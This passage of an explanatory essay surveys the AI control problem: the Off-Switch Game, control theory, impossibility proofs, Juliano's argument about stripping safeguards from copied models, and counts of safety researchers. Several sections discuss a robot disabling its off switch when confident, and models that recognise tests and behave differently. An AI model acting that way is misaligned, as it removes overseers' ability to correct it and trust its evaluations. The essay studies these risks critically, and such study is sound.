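The same researchers then modelled Turing's idea of switching off the power in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The robot can bypass the human and act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to stop it. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. Waiting has an expected value of 6, because a rational human will allow the action if it is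 good and stop it if it is bad. The paper proves that, in general, waiting for a rational human is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

If the human makes mistakes, the robot may have reason to disable the switch. In the same example, waiting is still worth 3 if the human chooses wrongly 30% of the time, but acting at once is better if she is wrong more than 40% of the time. A robot that was 90% sure of the action would not wait for anyone with an error rate above 10%. In this simple case, the robot defers only while the human makes fewer mistakes than it would make alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference is not always desirable, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

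That is a serious difficulty for a theory of control, because the control problem concerns machines that are more capable than people. Defenders can reply that people know things about their own wishes that even a very capable machine does not, and Russell says that the machine may never become completely certain. But a machine might be confident and wrong, and it would then disable the switch just when people needed it. Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty also did more harm when the robot had more actions available.

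Gans argues instead that the robot preserves its off switch because its interests mirror the human's, so his first condition does not hold and there was never a control problem. The game describes a machine worth building, but it does not explain how to build one or what to do about a machine with the wrong goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that their robot can learn about the action's value only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

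Others object to the assumption that people have a fixed θ. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls approaches of this kind "preferentist", because they treat human behaviour as approximately maximising a utility function and alignment as matching preferences. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a robot in an assistance game can be uncertain about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. The game also assumes that θ stays the same, but an AI that changes people's surroundings may change what they want. Russell calls the assumptions behind his approach "reasonable (if not strictly true)". The model can allow for people who make mistakes in pursuing stable wishes, but this does not cover people who have no settled wishes or whose wishes the machine has changed.

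A preference is also different from permission. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that a mandate to act requires more than an inferred preference. An assistant might correctly infer that its owner would like to resign, but it still should not send the resignation letter without permission.

Researchers have made more progress on the objection that the game is too hard to compute. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) write in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that finding the best strategies while the game is in progress is generally intractable. They identify a class of games that a robot can solve exactly, because a well-chosen human action reveals the goal in one step, and they test the method on a simple block-building task. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that another system, AssistanceZero, gave effective help in the computer game Minecraft with more than 10^400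 possible goals. A large number of possible goals therefore doesn't rule out effective help, at least when every goal is a structure to be built from blocks.

### What engineers mean by "controllable"

Control engineers have an exact definition of "controllable" that does not mention anyone's wishes. A system is controllable if, from any starting state, some sequence of inputs will bring it to any other state in a finite time. Consider two neighbouring rooms, with a unit in the first room that can heat or cool. Let T₁ and T₂ be the room temperatures, u the change the unit makes each minute, and k the fraction of the temperature difference that passes through the wall. Then

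next T₁ = T₁ + k(T₂ − T₁) + u

next T₂ = T₂ + k(T₁ − T₂)

If the wall insulates perfectly, k is zero and the unit cannot affect the second room, so the system is not controllable. If k is above zero, a unit that is powerful enough can bring the rooms to any pair of temperatures in two minutes.

Controllability only means that suitable inputs exist. An operator may not be able to find them, and a system that can be brought to a state can't always be kept there. The operator can bring the rooms to 18 and 24 degrees but cannot hold them at those temperatures, because heat keeps flowing through the wall. The definition also doesn't depend on who supplies the inputs. A chatbot that would produce any text, given the right prompt, would be highly controllable in this sense, and it would help anyone looking for instructions to make a weapon.

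Engineers distinguish controllability from observability and stability. A system is observable if an operator can work out its state from measurements, which Wiener's patient with ataxia could not do. It is stable if it settles back after a disturbance. Writers on AI often use "controllability" more loosely. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI safety requires effective controllability, uses the word to mean whether a deployed system remains subject to explicit authority when its default behaviour is unsafe or disputed.

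Edwin Chong wrote a column on the AI control problem in April 2017, when he was president of the IEEE Control Systems Society, a professional body for control engineers. The archive in the society's *President's Message* (2026) lists the column as "The Control Problem". In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Chong attributes the problem to "the lack of controllability of machines" and describes it as "one of controlling controllers". He thought it was not so different, in principle, from problems in control textbooks.

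The phrase is a good description. A thermostat and an AI agent that runs a factory are both controllers, so people who want to govern the agent need another controller on top of it. Engineers routinely stack controllers like this, but a capable agent, unlike a thermostat, might predict what its owner will do next and work around it. Chong also equates the lack of controllability with "instability (of sorts)", although the two are different. A broom balanced upright on someone's palm is unstable, but they can control it by moving their hand.

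In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that control theory should be central to alignment research and identifies two gaps in existing work. First, the work lacks formalisation. Researchers mostly report observations about particular models, which makes it hard to generalise results or compare methods. Second, the work is poorly coordinated. Researchers study everything from computer chips to regulation, but nobody has a clear account of how controls at one level affect controls at another. Perrier proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from hardware at the bottom to society at the top. Each layer has its own measurements and ways to intervene, but the layers also affect each other. For example, poor training data in one layer could undermine a safety filter in the next.

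A toy problem connects two of these layers. At each training step, an engineer subtracts a correction u from the model's weights w, and random noise also shifts the weights. A safety score y, such as a measure of toxicity, is a weighted sum of the weights plus more noise. The engineer wants to keep y near a target without making large corrections. The standard solution is to estimate the weights from the noisy scores and set u in proportion to the estimate. A theorem guarantees that no other method balances these two goals better on average.

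The guarantee applies to the toy model but not to language models, whose toxicity is not a weighted sum of their billions of weights. Perrier's printed solution also always pushes the weights towards zero, so it is optimal only when the target score is zero. Setting every weight to zero would prevent toxic output, but it would also make the network useless.

Perrier's account of the two gaps is more convincing than the proposed solution. Perrier answers the objection about complexity by pointing to robust control, a set of methods that tolerate errors in an engineer's model of the system. These methods need a limit on how wrong the model can be, and the paper does not give one for language models. Another objection is that AI systems exploit flaws in any stated objective. Perrier replies that this affects every method based on optimisation, which is true, but it means that control theory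 has the same problem of deciding which objective to set.

### Two proposals from 2026

Chin and colleagues complain that even authors who discuss loss of control at length do not first define control. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set attainable goals that are not certain to be met anyway, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a set of desired states of the world. To be in control, people must be able to set and change their goals, and they need a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. They also need enough different responses to deal with whatever gets in the way, and the parts of their system must not work against each other.

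This definition concerns what people can achieve, whether or not they can give orders to an AI. A farmer who controls the field well but cannot cook will still go hungry. People could lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if AI systems disrupted the food supply by accident. The definition uses ideas from control theory but leaves out the quantities that would make it testable, such as how reliably people must achieve their goals.

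*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) offers a more mathematical proposal called Aligned-PAC. It extends "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of when success on a sample of examples carries over to new ones. It uses many separate requirements instead of trying to write down everything people want in one objective. Each requirement has a distribution D of situations, a loss function ℓ that measures how badly the system does in each situation, and a threshold τ. The system meets the requirement if its average loss over D is no higher than τ. The aim is to minimise the probability that the system fails a requirement drawn at random from the whole family.

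The thresholds prevent good performance on one requirement from hiding failure on another. Suppose engineers train a self-driving car to imitate human drivers. One version is slightly better at predicting where people will steer on a wide, empty road, while another responds better to rare hazards. The first may have the better average score because empty roads are common, even though it is far more dangerous. Under Aligned-PAC, once the car imitates routine driving well enough, further improvement there cannot make up for collisions.

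Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also define a "mis-alignment gap", the difference between how badly a system violates requirements in the whole family and how badly it violates the ones used in training. They measure a violation as the square of the amount by which the loss exceeds its threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1. Anyone who can draw new requirements from the family can estimate the gap. Their simplest method needs 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 examples to estimate it to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. A small gap is reassuring only if the system also did well on the training requirements.

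This makes part of alignment measurable, which most definitions do not. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that somebody still has to choose requirements that capture what people want, and that nobody knows when success will carry over to new requirements. Their main objective also ignores how bad each failure is, so helping to start a war counts the same as rolling through a stop sign unless the family of requirements gives it extra weight. The guarantees assume that test situations resemble real ones, so they do not cover a system that recognises tests and behaves differently during them. The framework also does not include a person who can intervene, so a system could score perfectly even if nobody could stop it.

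### What a full statement would specify

Yampolskiy's question might be stated formally as the task of building a machine such that, with probability at least p over a period T, a given group of people can always bring about any outcome in a set G within time t, while gaining at least a benefit b. Whether such a machine exists, or whether any general procedure could recognise one, would be a separate question, and anyone trying to answer it would first have to settle several things.

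- Who the people are, and whose order counts when they disagree. A single H or θ hides this choice, and a rule for combining preferences would not by itself say who may give an order.
- Which outcomes belong in G. Stopping the machine is an obvious candidate, but people also need to be able to change their minds about what they want. If the benefit b depends on chance, the statement has to say how much risk they will accept to get it.
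- How small t has to be. Wiener's point about speed applies here, since a perfectly good off switch does not help if it takes an hour to reach and the machine needs a minute.
- What the machine can do in response. The statement has to say whether it can disable the switch, influence people's wishes or build a more powerful successor, because a proof that leaves out one of these abilities does not apply to a machine that has it.
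- What p covers. It should include the chance that the mathematical model is wrong, which for a superintelligent machine may be much larger than the chance of bad luck within the model.
- What evidence would show that a real machine meets the conditions. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) notes that earlier formal work has mostly asked how a machine might learn aligned behaviour, with much less on how to evaluate a system already in use. An inspector would need a test that still worked if the machine was trying to pass it.

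## Has anyone shown that it can or cannot be solved?

Nobody has proved that the control problem can or can't be solved. Yampolskiy argues that it can't, and his 2022 paper supports this with a few short proofs of his own and a long survey of impossibility results from other fields. Most of the mathematics concerns the narrower question of whether one computer program can reliably check that another is safe.

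### Yampolskiy's case

He writes that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is unsolvable before they spend resources on it, but that he could find no proof or rigorous argument that the control problem is solvable even in principle. He therefore places the burden of proof on anyone who thinks it is solvable, and would ideally have them meet it by producing a solution.

It is reasonable to ask a company that wants to build a superintelligence for proof that the control problem can be solved, but odd to ask researchers for it, because people usually find out whether a problem is solvable by working on it. Inventors, for example, worked on heavier-than-air flight without waiting for proof that it was possible.

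Yampolskiy then argues that each of his four types of control gives up either safety or control. His argument against explicit control, in which a machine follows orders literally, is a paradox about the order "Disobey!" If the machine obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. So no machine can obey every possible order. Soldiers can't either, but armies still command them. A machine that ignored this one order but stopped whenever its owner said "stop" would give the owner nearly everything they wanted from explicit control.

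He argues against delegated control by considering Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that does what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The AI would serve this improved version of humanity, whose wishes might horrify people today and might even include an end to human reproduction. He adds that an adviser with our values "would not be very useful", and concludes that a useful one must have different values and is therefore unsafe. But a doctor can share a patient's wish to get well and still be useful, because the doctor knows more medicine. He has no separate proof for the two intermediate types of control, which he treats as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

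He next argues that there are limits to what people can know about a superior mind. If a person could predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, he reasons, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. People also cannot fully understand every possible mind, because a human brain has a finite number of states and some minds have more. And nobody can be completely certain that a proof of safety contains no mistakes.

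Despite these limits, people can know many useful things about a system. A weak chess player cannot predict a champion program's next move, but can predict that it will only move its bishops diagonally. A schoolchild can prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even, though there are more even numbers than possible states of the child's brain. An operator mostly needs to know particular facts, such as that the machine will not disable its off switch. A proof that control is impossible would have to show that people cannot know those facts, and a general limit on prediction does not show this.

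### Programs that check programs

The best-known mathematical argument starts from the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, and in the 1930s Turing proved that no program can determine which will happen for every program and input. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, using a story about a librarian whose catalogue lists whether each book will have a sequel. One author announces that he will look up his own entry and do the opposite, so whatever the librarian writes there will be wrong. Similarly, a programmer could write a program that runs the supposed halting test on itself and then does the opposite of what the test predicts.

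Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result to almost any question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no general test can correctly separate the two groups in every case. Whether a program ever prints the letter X is undecidable, and so is whether it ever does harm. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as its length.

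In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to the control problem. Suppose there were a perfect test for whether a program would harm people. For any program T, one could write a new program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful if T finishes. The new program is harmful exactly when T halts, so the test would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so no such test exists. They call a superintelligence containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would need the perfect test, so they conclude that containment is impossible.

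The proof's definition requires the strategy to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. The proof does not rule out a checker that runs only the programs it can prove harmless and blocks everything else. Such a checker would also block some harmless programs, and the important question is how much useful work it would still allow.

Alfonseca and colleagues think that a superintelligence restricted enough to be proved safe would have too little use. Engineers can already prove things about restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, but a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics or poverty would have to take in the state of the whole world. This judgement is plausible for existing tools, though the theorem doesn't establish it. They also acknowledge that people sensibly use their phones even though nobody can prove that opening an app won't start a nuclear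 war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, because a superintelligence might look for ways around its owner's controls, which a phone app doesn't do.

One of their examples shows that undecidability may matter little in a particular case. A "busy beaver" is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general method can identify busy beavers. When they wrote, about forty candidates with five states remained unsettled. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled them all with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that a program two programmers had found in 1989 is the busy beaver for five states.

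### One safe design would be enough

Rice's theorem rules out a test that works on every program, but a designer needs only one program and a proof that it is safe. Yampolskiy grants that such a proof is possible for tic-tac-toe, and he notes that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result "only for arbitrary programs". He also quotes Russell, who replies to arguments of this kind that "we would be toast" if the task were to take a highly intelligent machine and work out how to control it, but that people get to design the machine.

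Yampolskiy agrees with this in theory but doubts that it will help in practice. He observes that a leading machine-learning conference may have 10,000 participants, of whom perhaps 100 attend a workshop on safety. Even if those 100 are ten times as productive as everyone else, he estimates only a 9% chance that the first general AI will be designed with safety in mind, and a 91% chance that people will have to deal with an arbitrary AI.

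This changes the question from whether anyone can solve the problem to whether the right people will finish first. The calculation also treats a carelessly built AI as an arbitrary program, although its makers would still know its architecture and could test it. A better reason for doubt is that nobody writes a neural network line by line. Engineers choose the training method, and training produces the network, so they are somewhere between a programmer and someone given a machine of unknown origin.

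Melo and colleagues describe how a designer could avoid the general problem by building systems only from parts and operations already proven to be acceptable. Their simplest method is a filter. A judge function takes the input and the proposed output, and returns 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. If it returns 0, the system gives a harmless default response instead, so every output of the finished system is acceptable according to the judge function. This works with any model that is certain to finish running. An AI agent that runs in a loop might never finish, so they would add a counter that forces it to stop after a set number of steps.

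The filter moves the difficulty into J, as they acknowledge. To reject a harmful plan, J has to recognise the harm, which may require knowing a great deal about the world. The filter also needs a default response that is safe in every situation. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a self-driving car in the fast lane has no comparable safe default.

They also claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, which is true only if the inputs are limited as well. Consider a program that takes any even number above 2 and reports whether it is the sum of two primes. It always halts, but proving that it never answers "no" would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, a famous claim about prime numbers. If inputs have a fixed length, somebody could in principle try them all, but the possible 300-bit inputs already outnumber the atoms in the observable universe.

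Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replied in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He accepts that people can in principle check a single, fixed, finite system. However, a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot implies that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite systems, and a general AI might keep turning itself into a different one. He proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a safe program will still be safe after it next modifies itself. He thinks a second AI supervising the first would not help, because it would need a supervisor too. He concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing what it does.

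The theorem is sound, but that conclusion does not follow from it. Suppose a program displays a number, rewrites itself every night so that the number goes up by one, and counts as safe if it never displays 13. A copy that starts at 12 becomes unsafe overnight, so the example meets the conditions of the theorem. A copy that starts at 14 will keep changing forever, but it will never display 13 because its number only goes up. The theorem shows that no single method works for every starting program, but some changing programs can still be proved safe. Gumbau Mezquita mentions ways to avoid this limit, such as allowing only a fixed set of self-modifications, and argues that they reduce the system's ability to improve. He also grants that whether a particular system will ever fail is an empirical question.

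Another of his results is more worrying for present practice. For any method that tests a system's behaviour on a finite number of cases, he constructs a system that behaves well in exactly those cases and badly in all others, and that keeps passing as both it and the tests change. Anyone who knows which cases the tests cover can easily build such a system, and a model that could recognise when it was being tested might do something similar. The result does not apply to an inspector who reads the program itself, as people do to verify tic-tac-toe programs, but neural networks are very hard to read.

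Some other recent papers draw broad conclusions from similar mathematics. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) presents five barriers to finding, checking and training aligned systems, and includes a theorem that there is no universal alignment technique. That theorem still allows for a technique that works on one useful system. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, start from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They argue that a general AI will run into such statements and have to guess, and that this makes full alignment impossible. But an AI that cannot prove some fact about numbers might still reliably avoid a specific harm, such as poisoning someone. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025)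 also proves that there are truths no AI system can verify, and notes that people have similar limits.

### How safe is safe enough?

Yampolskiy could accept most of these objections, because his conclusion is about complete safety. He thinks people can achieve "safer AI" but never "100% safe AI", and that when extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety". *Why They Disagree* (2025) describes a podcast interview in which he made a version of this argument, comparing permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He said it would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, with no second chance after a disaster.

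No branch of engineering guarantees perfect safety. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe, for example, allow a failure that could destroy an airliner only if it is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) proposes a similar approach to AI, arguing that the risk left after safety measures can be acceptable if it is limited and justified and if people can revise their assessment of it. Taking every available precaution is not enough, since the remaining risk might still be too high. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) goes further and argues that aiming for perfectly safe general AI reflects a misunderstanding of what general intelligence is.

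Yampolskiy is right that small risks add up. A 1% chance of catastrophe every year comes to about 63% over a century. But people can keep the total low by reducing the yearly risk quickly enough, even if they never eliminate it. If that risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total would stay below 2% forever. Also, not every bug causes a catastrophe, so a system could have many bugs and still be very unlikely to kill everyone.

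It is much harder to show that the risk of an AI catastrophe is that low. Aviation engineers can measure how often parts fail, install spares and learn from crashes, but nobody could investigate an accident that killed everyone. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that an AI's average performance is a poor guide to its worst behaviour, particularly if someone is trying to provoke it. If a system scores 99.9% on a safety test, the 0.1% of cases it failed are more informative than the score. The comparison with aviation therefore supports the claim that nobody yet knows how to show that a superintelligence would be safe enough, which is more modest than Yampolskiy's.

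His own paper is less absolute in places. He describes a possible balance in which a system gives up some capability for some control and is "very beneficial" with "only a limited degree of risk". He ends by calling for more funding and effort because "we can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts". This advice makes sense only if some imperfect levels of safety are better than others.

### Every AI, everywhere

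Yampolskiy reprints Juliano's impossibility proof for a global version of the problem, in which no advanced AI anywhere may escape human control. Suppose engineers have built an AI, proved it safe and encrypted the program to protect it. The computer must decrypt the instructions to run them, so someone with a copy can run the program in a simulated computer and record the decrypted instructions. They can then remove the safeguards and distribute the altered program so widely that nobody can recall it. In Juliano's alternative proof, someone independently invents an equally capable AI without safeguards and distributes that.

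Both arguments show what could happen under certain assumptions. The thief must get hold of a copy, remove the safeguards without ruining the program, and find enough computing power to run it, all without being stopped by anyone, including the safe AI. The alternative proof assumes its own conclusion, that a dangerous AI exists, and also assumes that this AI is freely available.

The point still matters for policy, because once a developer has published a model for download, its safeguards depend on what users choose to do with it. Governments and companies would need to control who can copy the most dangerous systems and who has the computers to run them, and decide what happens when someone breaks the rules. The proof does not show that such measures must fail, because it does not cover them. It also does not show whether a safe design is possible, and the version with the stolen copy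 assumes that engineers have already built one.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues suggest instead encouraging competition among many AI systems with different goals, so that no single system could dominate. They argue that the chance of all the systems turning harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. With ten independent systems, each with a 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. But the chance that at least one does is about 65%, and in the global version of the control problem one may be enough. Real systems are also unlikely to be independent if companies train them on similar data. The researchers tested their idea by having chatbots debate environmental ethics while people and other chatbots tried to change their opinions, which is very different from testing whether one AI could restrain another.

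### What an impossibility proof would have to show

Yudkowsky, who is very pessimistic about the problem, describes what a proof of impossibility would have to show in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. It would have to show either that an AI cannot copy or modify itself many times while keeping its goals knowably stable, or that nobody can knowably tie an AI's decisions to the results its programmers intended. In either case, the proof would have to show that even a low total probability of failure is unachievable, not just that success cannot be guaranteed.

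None of the theorems above does this. Gumbau Mezquita's work on self-modification comes closest to the first alternative, but his theorem is about a method that would give the right answer for every program. Yudkowsky's condition requires a proof that no suitable AI exists, even one built specifically to keep its goals stable. He writes that an impossibility claim covers every approach anyone will ever think of, and "it only takes a single counterexample" to refute it.

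Christiano has a different reply, also recorded by Yampolskiy. He argues that clean algorithmic problems usually turn out within ten years to be either solvable or provably impossible, so early failures are weak evidence that a problem is hard unless they produce a proof. The ten-year figure is doubtful as a general rule. Computer scientists posed the P versus NP question, about whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve, in 1971 and had not settled it fifty years later. His more general point does not depend on the figure, since a few years without a solution are to be expected whether a problem is impossible or just hard.

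If the clean version of the control problem is impossible to solve, Christiano expects a messier version to remain, which would take more concerted effort but might break down into a long list of fairly easy tasks. He also thinks a proof of impossibility would be useful, because nobody wants to build an AI that will turn against them, and companies and governments would find it easier to agree not to build one if they knew they could not make it safe.

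## How many people work on it?

About 1,100 people worked on AI safety in September 2025, according to the most detailed public count. About 600 of them did technical research, and the other 500 worked mostly on policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 the same author had estimated 400 people, 300 of them technical. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours cites the figure of 1,100 in its guide *Loss of control* but suspects it is too low, and estimates that "a few thousand people" now work on major AI risks.

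These figures all cover AI safety in general, so they include many people whose work may have little to do with controlling a superintelligence.

### How the count works

The count is in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one. Its author looked for organisations that do safety work using web searches and Gemini Deep Research, Google's AI research tool, then checked each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications and guessed how many FTEs it had.

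The technical list has 70 entries, and those still active have 620 FTEs in total. The largest is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, with 50. Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. More than half of the entries have five people or fewer, and Yampolskiy is listed as an organisation of one. The non-technical list has 45 entries and 489 FTEs, including 50 at the European AI Office.

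The author fitted an exponential curve to the technical numbers for 2010 to 2025. The curve rises by 21% a year, doubling in a little over three and a half years, and would reach about 790 technical FTEs by December 2026 if that pace continued. A straight line fits the non-technical numbers well, though they rose faster from about 2023. On Google Scholar, 45 researchers listed AI governance as an interest in 2022, and more than 300 did in 2025.

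The 21% growth figure is less reliable than it looks, because the author didn't know how many people each organisation had employed in earlier years and assumed that each had its 2025 staff from the year it opened. This overstates the early numbers and makes growth look too slow. For example, it gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. The count includes about 50 technical FTEs for 2015, but a reader who was around at the time remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI.

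Comparing the 2022 estimate of 300 with the 2025 count of 620 gives a faster growth rate, about 27% a year. This is probably an overestimate, because the 2025 count includes organisations that the 2022 estimate missed.

The wider search also makes it hard to judge the author's earlier forecast. The 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and the author counted 620, which is 28% more. The field may have grown faster than expected, but some of the extra people had been working on safety all along. Another reader noticed that the author's figures for past years were all higher in the second count, and inferred that the 2025 figure was probably too low as well. The reader suggested that the true number was perhaps 50 to 100% higher, which would put the technical total between 930 and 1,240.

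### Who is missing, and who may not belong

The most serious objection, which the author accepted, came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. The researcher pointed out that the author had counted only people at AI safety organisations, although many people work on AI safety elsewhere. The count would miss, for example, a university computer scientist who might spend half of each week on new alignment methods but call herself a language-model researcher.

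The same researcher put the Berkeley center's technical staff at about 18, but the list has 10. The technical list also has only one group in China, at Peking University, although other Chinese groups openly describe their work as AI safety.

The lists also overcount in places. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The non-technical list counts 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that studies AI ethics and the humanities as well as policy. Someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to governing the most powerful AI systems, and expected the same of other broad institutes on the list.

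The omissions are probably larger than the overcounts. Cutting the Leverhulme Centre's headcount to a quarter and deleting the smaller Apart entry would remove fewer than 30 people, while a few dozen missing university groups could easily add several hundred. 80,000 Hours also thinks the total is probably an undercount, for much the same reason as the Berkeley researcher. But its own estimate of a "few thousand" is not simply a corrected version of the 1,100, because it includes people working on all major risks from AI, and 80,000 Hours says that not all of them focus on AI systems that seek power.

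Neither figure measures how many people work on the control problem as Yampolskiy defines it. The technical list gives a rough indication, because its author assigned each organisation a research category. Four categories are close to Yampolskiy's question: agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems), theoretical safety research, value learning and provably safe AI. The active organisations in those four have 16 FTEs in total. Those in the "AI control" category, which uses the term in its narrow sense, have another 11.

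The real number is higher, because a single label doesn't cover all the work of a large organisation. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs are counted under interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, though the company also does other safety research. Experiments on today's models may also be the best preparation for controlling stronger ones. Even so, the theoretical side of the subject is tiny, and one of its oldest groups, Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has left it. The institute had 10 technical FTEs until 2024 and now appears only in the non-technical list, with five people in advocacy.

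### Safety staff at the AI companies

Safety staff at the companies that build the most capable models are hard to count from outside. Several readers thought the figures for Anthropic and DeepMind were too low, and one put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Olson (2026) made a separate estimate in a March newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. She wrote that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which would mean a few hundred at most, and called this a rough estimate.

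A few hundred is still more than the 105 FTEs that the September 2025 count gives for OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic combined, including governance staff. The gap could reflect hiring, people the earlier count missed, or a broader idea of what safety staff do. In *Safety's rounding error*, a short commentary on the column, Mentat objects that the column doesn't define "safety". Alignment researchers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, content moderators and policy staff have different jobs, and an AI company could employ many of them without anyone working on the control problem. Mentat also points out that a combined total for several companies hides large differences between them.

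Reorganisations in 2026 made counting even harder. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged its safety and research work under a new vice-president in July. A month later, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed.

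A count based on team names would change a lot after a merger like this, even if everybody went on doing the same work. A company could also keep a safety team on its organisation chart but give its members other things to do, and the count wouldn't change. Outsiders would need to know how people spend their time, which a staff page doesn't show.

Total staff numbers are easier to find. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which takes the figures from the company's registration filing. That increase is about four times the number of people in the whole field of AI safety, according to the 2025 count. Some of the new employees do safety research and many others work in sales, law or finance, but the reported figures do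 not separate them.

Headcount is also becoming a weaker measure of how much work gets done. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

### How many people make AI more capable?

To judge whether 1,100 people is a small number, we can compare it with the number who build AI. The best recent figure comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States were AI development workers in March 2026. CSET counts people who design, train, fine-tune, scale and deploy AI systems in jobs that need specialised knowledge, but not people who only use AI tools at work.

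CSET's researchers trained a program to recognise such jobs in American job advertisements. The advertisements included 331,445 of them in 2025. The researchers then estimated the size of the workforce from a large set of employee profiles. Their total is well below earlier estimates of the "AI workforce", which often counted people who use AI along with those who build it.

The table compares this workforce with three counts of safety workers. For the widest definition it takes "a few thousand" to mean 3,000.

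| Who counts as working on safety | People | US AI developers per safety worker |
|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers on the 2025 list | 620 | about 840 |
| Everyone on the 2025 lists | about 1,100 | about 470 |
| Everyone working on major AI risks, as 80,000 Hours estimates | about 3,000 | about 170 |

Under all three definitions, the number of safety workers is less than 1% of the number of American AI developers. But this comparison has two large faults, which skew it in opposite directions. The first is that the safety figures cover the whole world while CSET's figure covers only the United States, so the worldwide gap between safety workers and developers must be wider than the table suggests.

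The other fault is that most AI developers are not trying to make the most advanced models more capable. Someone who adapts an existing model to sort a bank's customer complaints is an AI developer by CSET's definition, but has almost no effect on how soon anyone builds a superintelligence. CSET does not say how many of the 519,000 do capabilities research. If one in fifty did, or about 10,400 people, there would be 17 capabilities researchers for each technical safety researcher on the 2025 list, and three or four for each person in the widest group.

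The ratio therefore depends far more on who counts as a capabilities researcher than on who counts as a safety researcher. Yampolskiy's estimate that 1% of attendees at a conference were safety researchers is higher than any share in the table, but it would be too low if capabilities research were as small as in the example. Under all these assumptions, more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe. No single figure for the ratio will be reliable until someone counts capabilities researchers directly.

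Growth is a little easier to compare. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or 78% a year, and Anthropic has since grown faster than that. These figures include employees who aren't researchers. To keep up with the companies as a whole, technical safety staff would have had to grow several times faster than 21% a year, and there is no sign in the 2025 data that they did.

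The field is small compared with other causes. 80,000 Hours estimates that about as many people work on all major AI risks as work for the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity with between 3,000 and 4,000 employees. But AI safety may not need as many people as conservation does. Nobody knows whether the control problem is more like reaching the Moon, which took the Apollo programme about 400,000 people, or like working out the law of gravitation, which Newton did more or less alone.

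### The training pipeline

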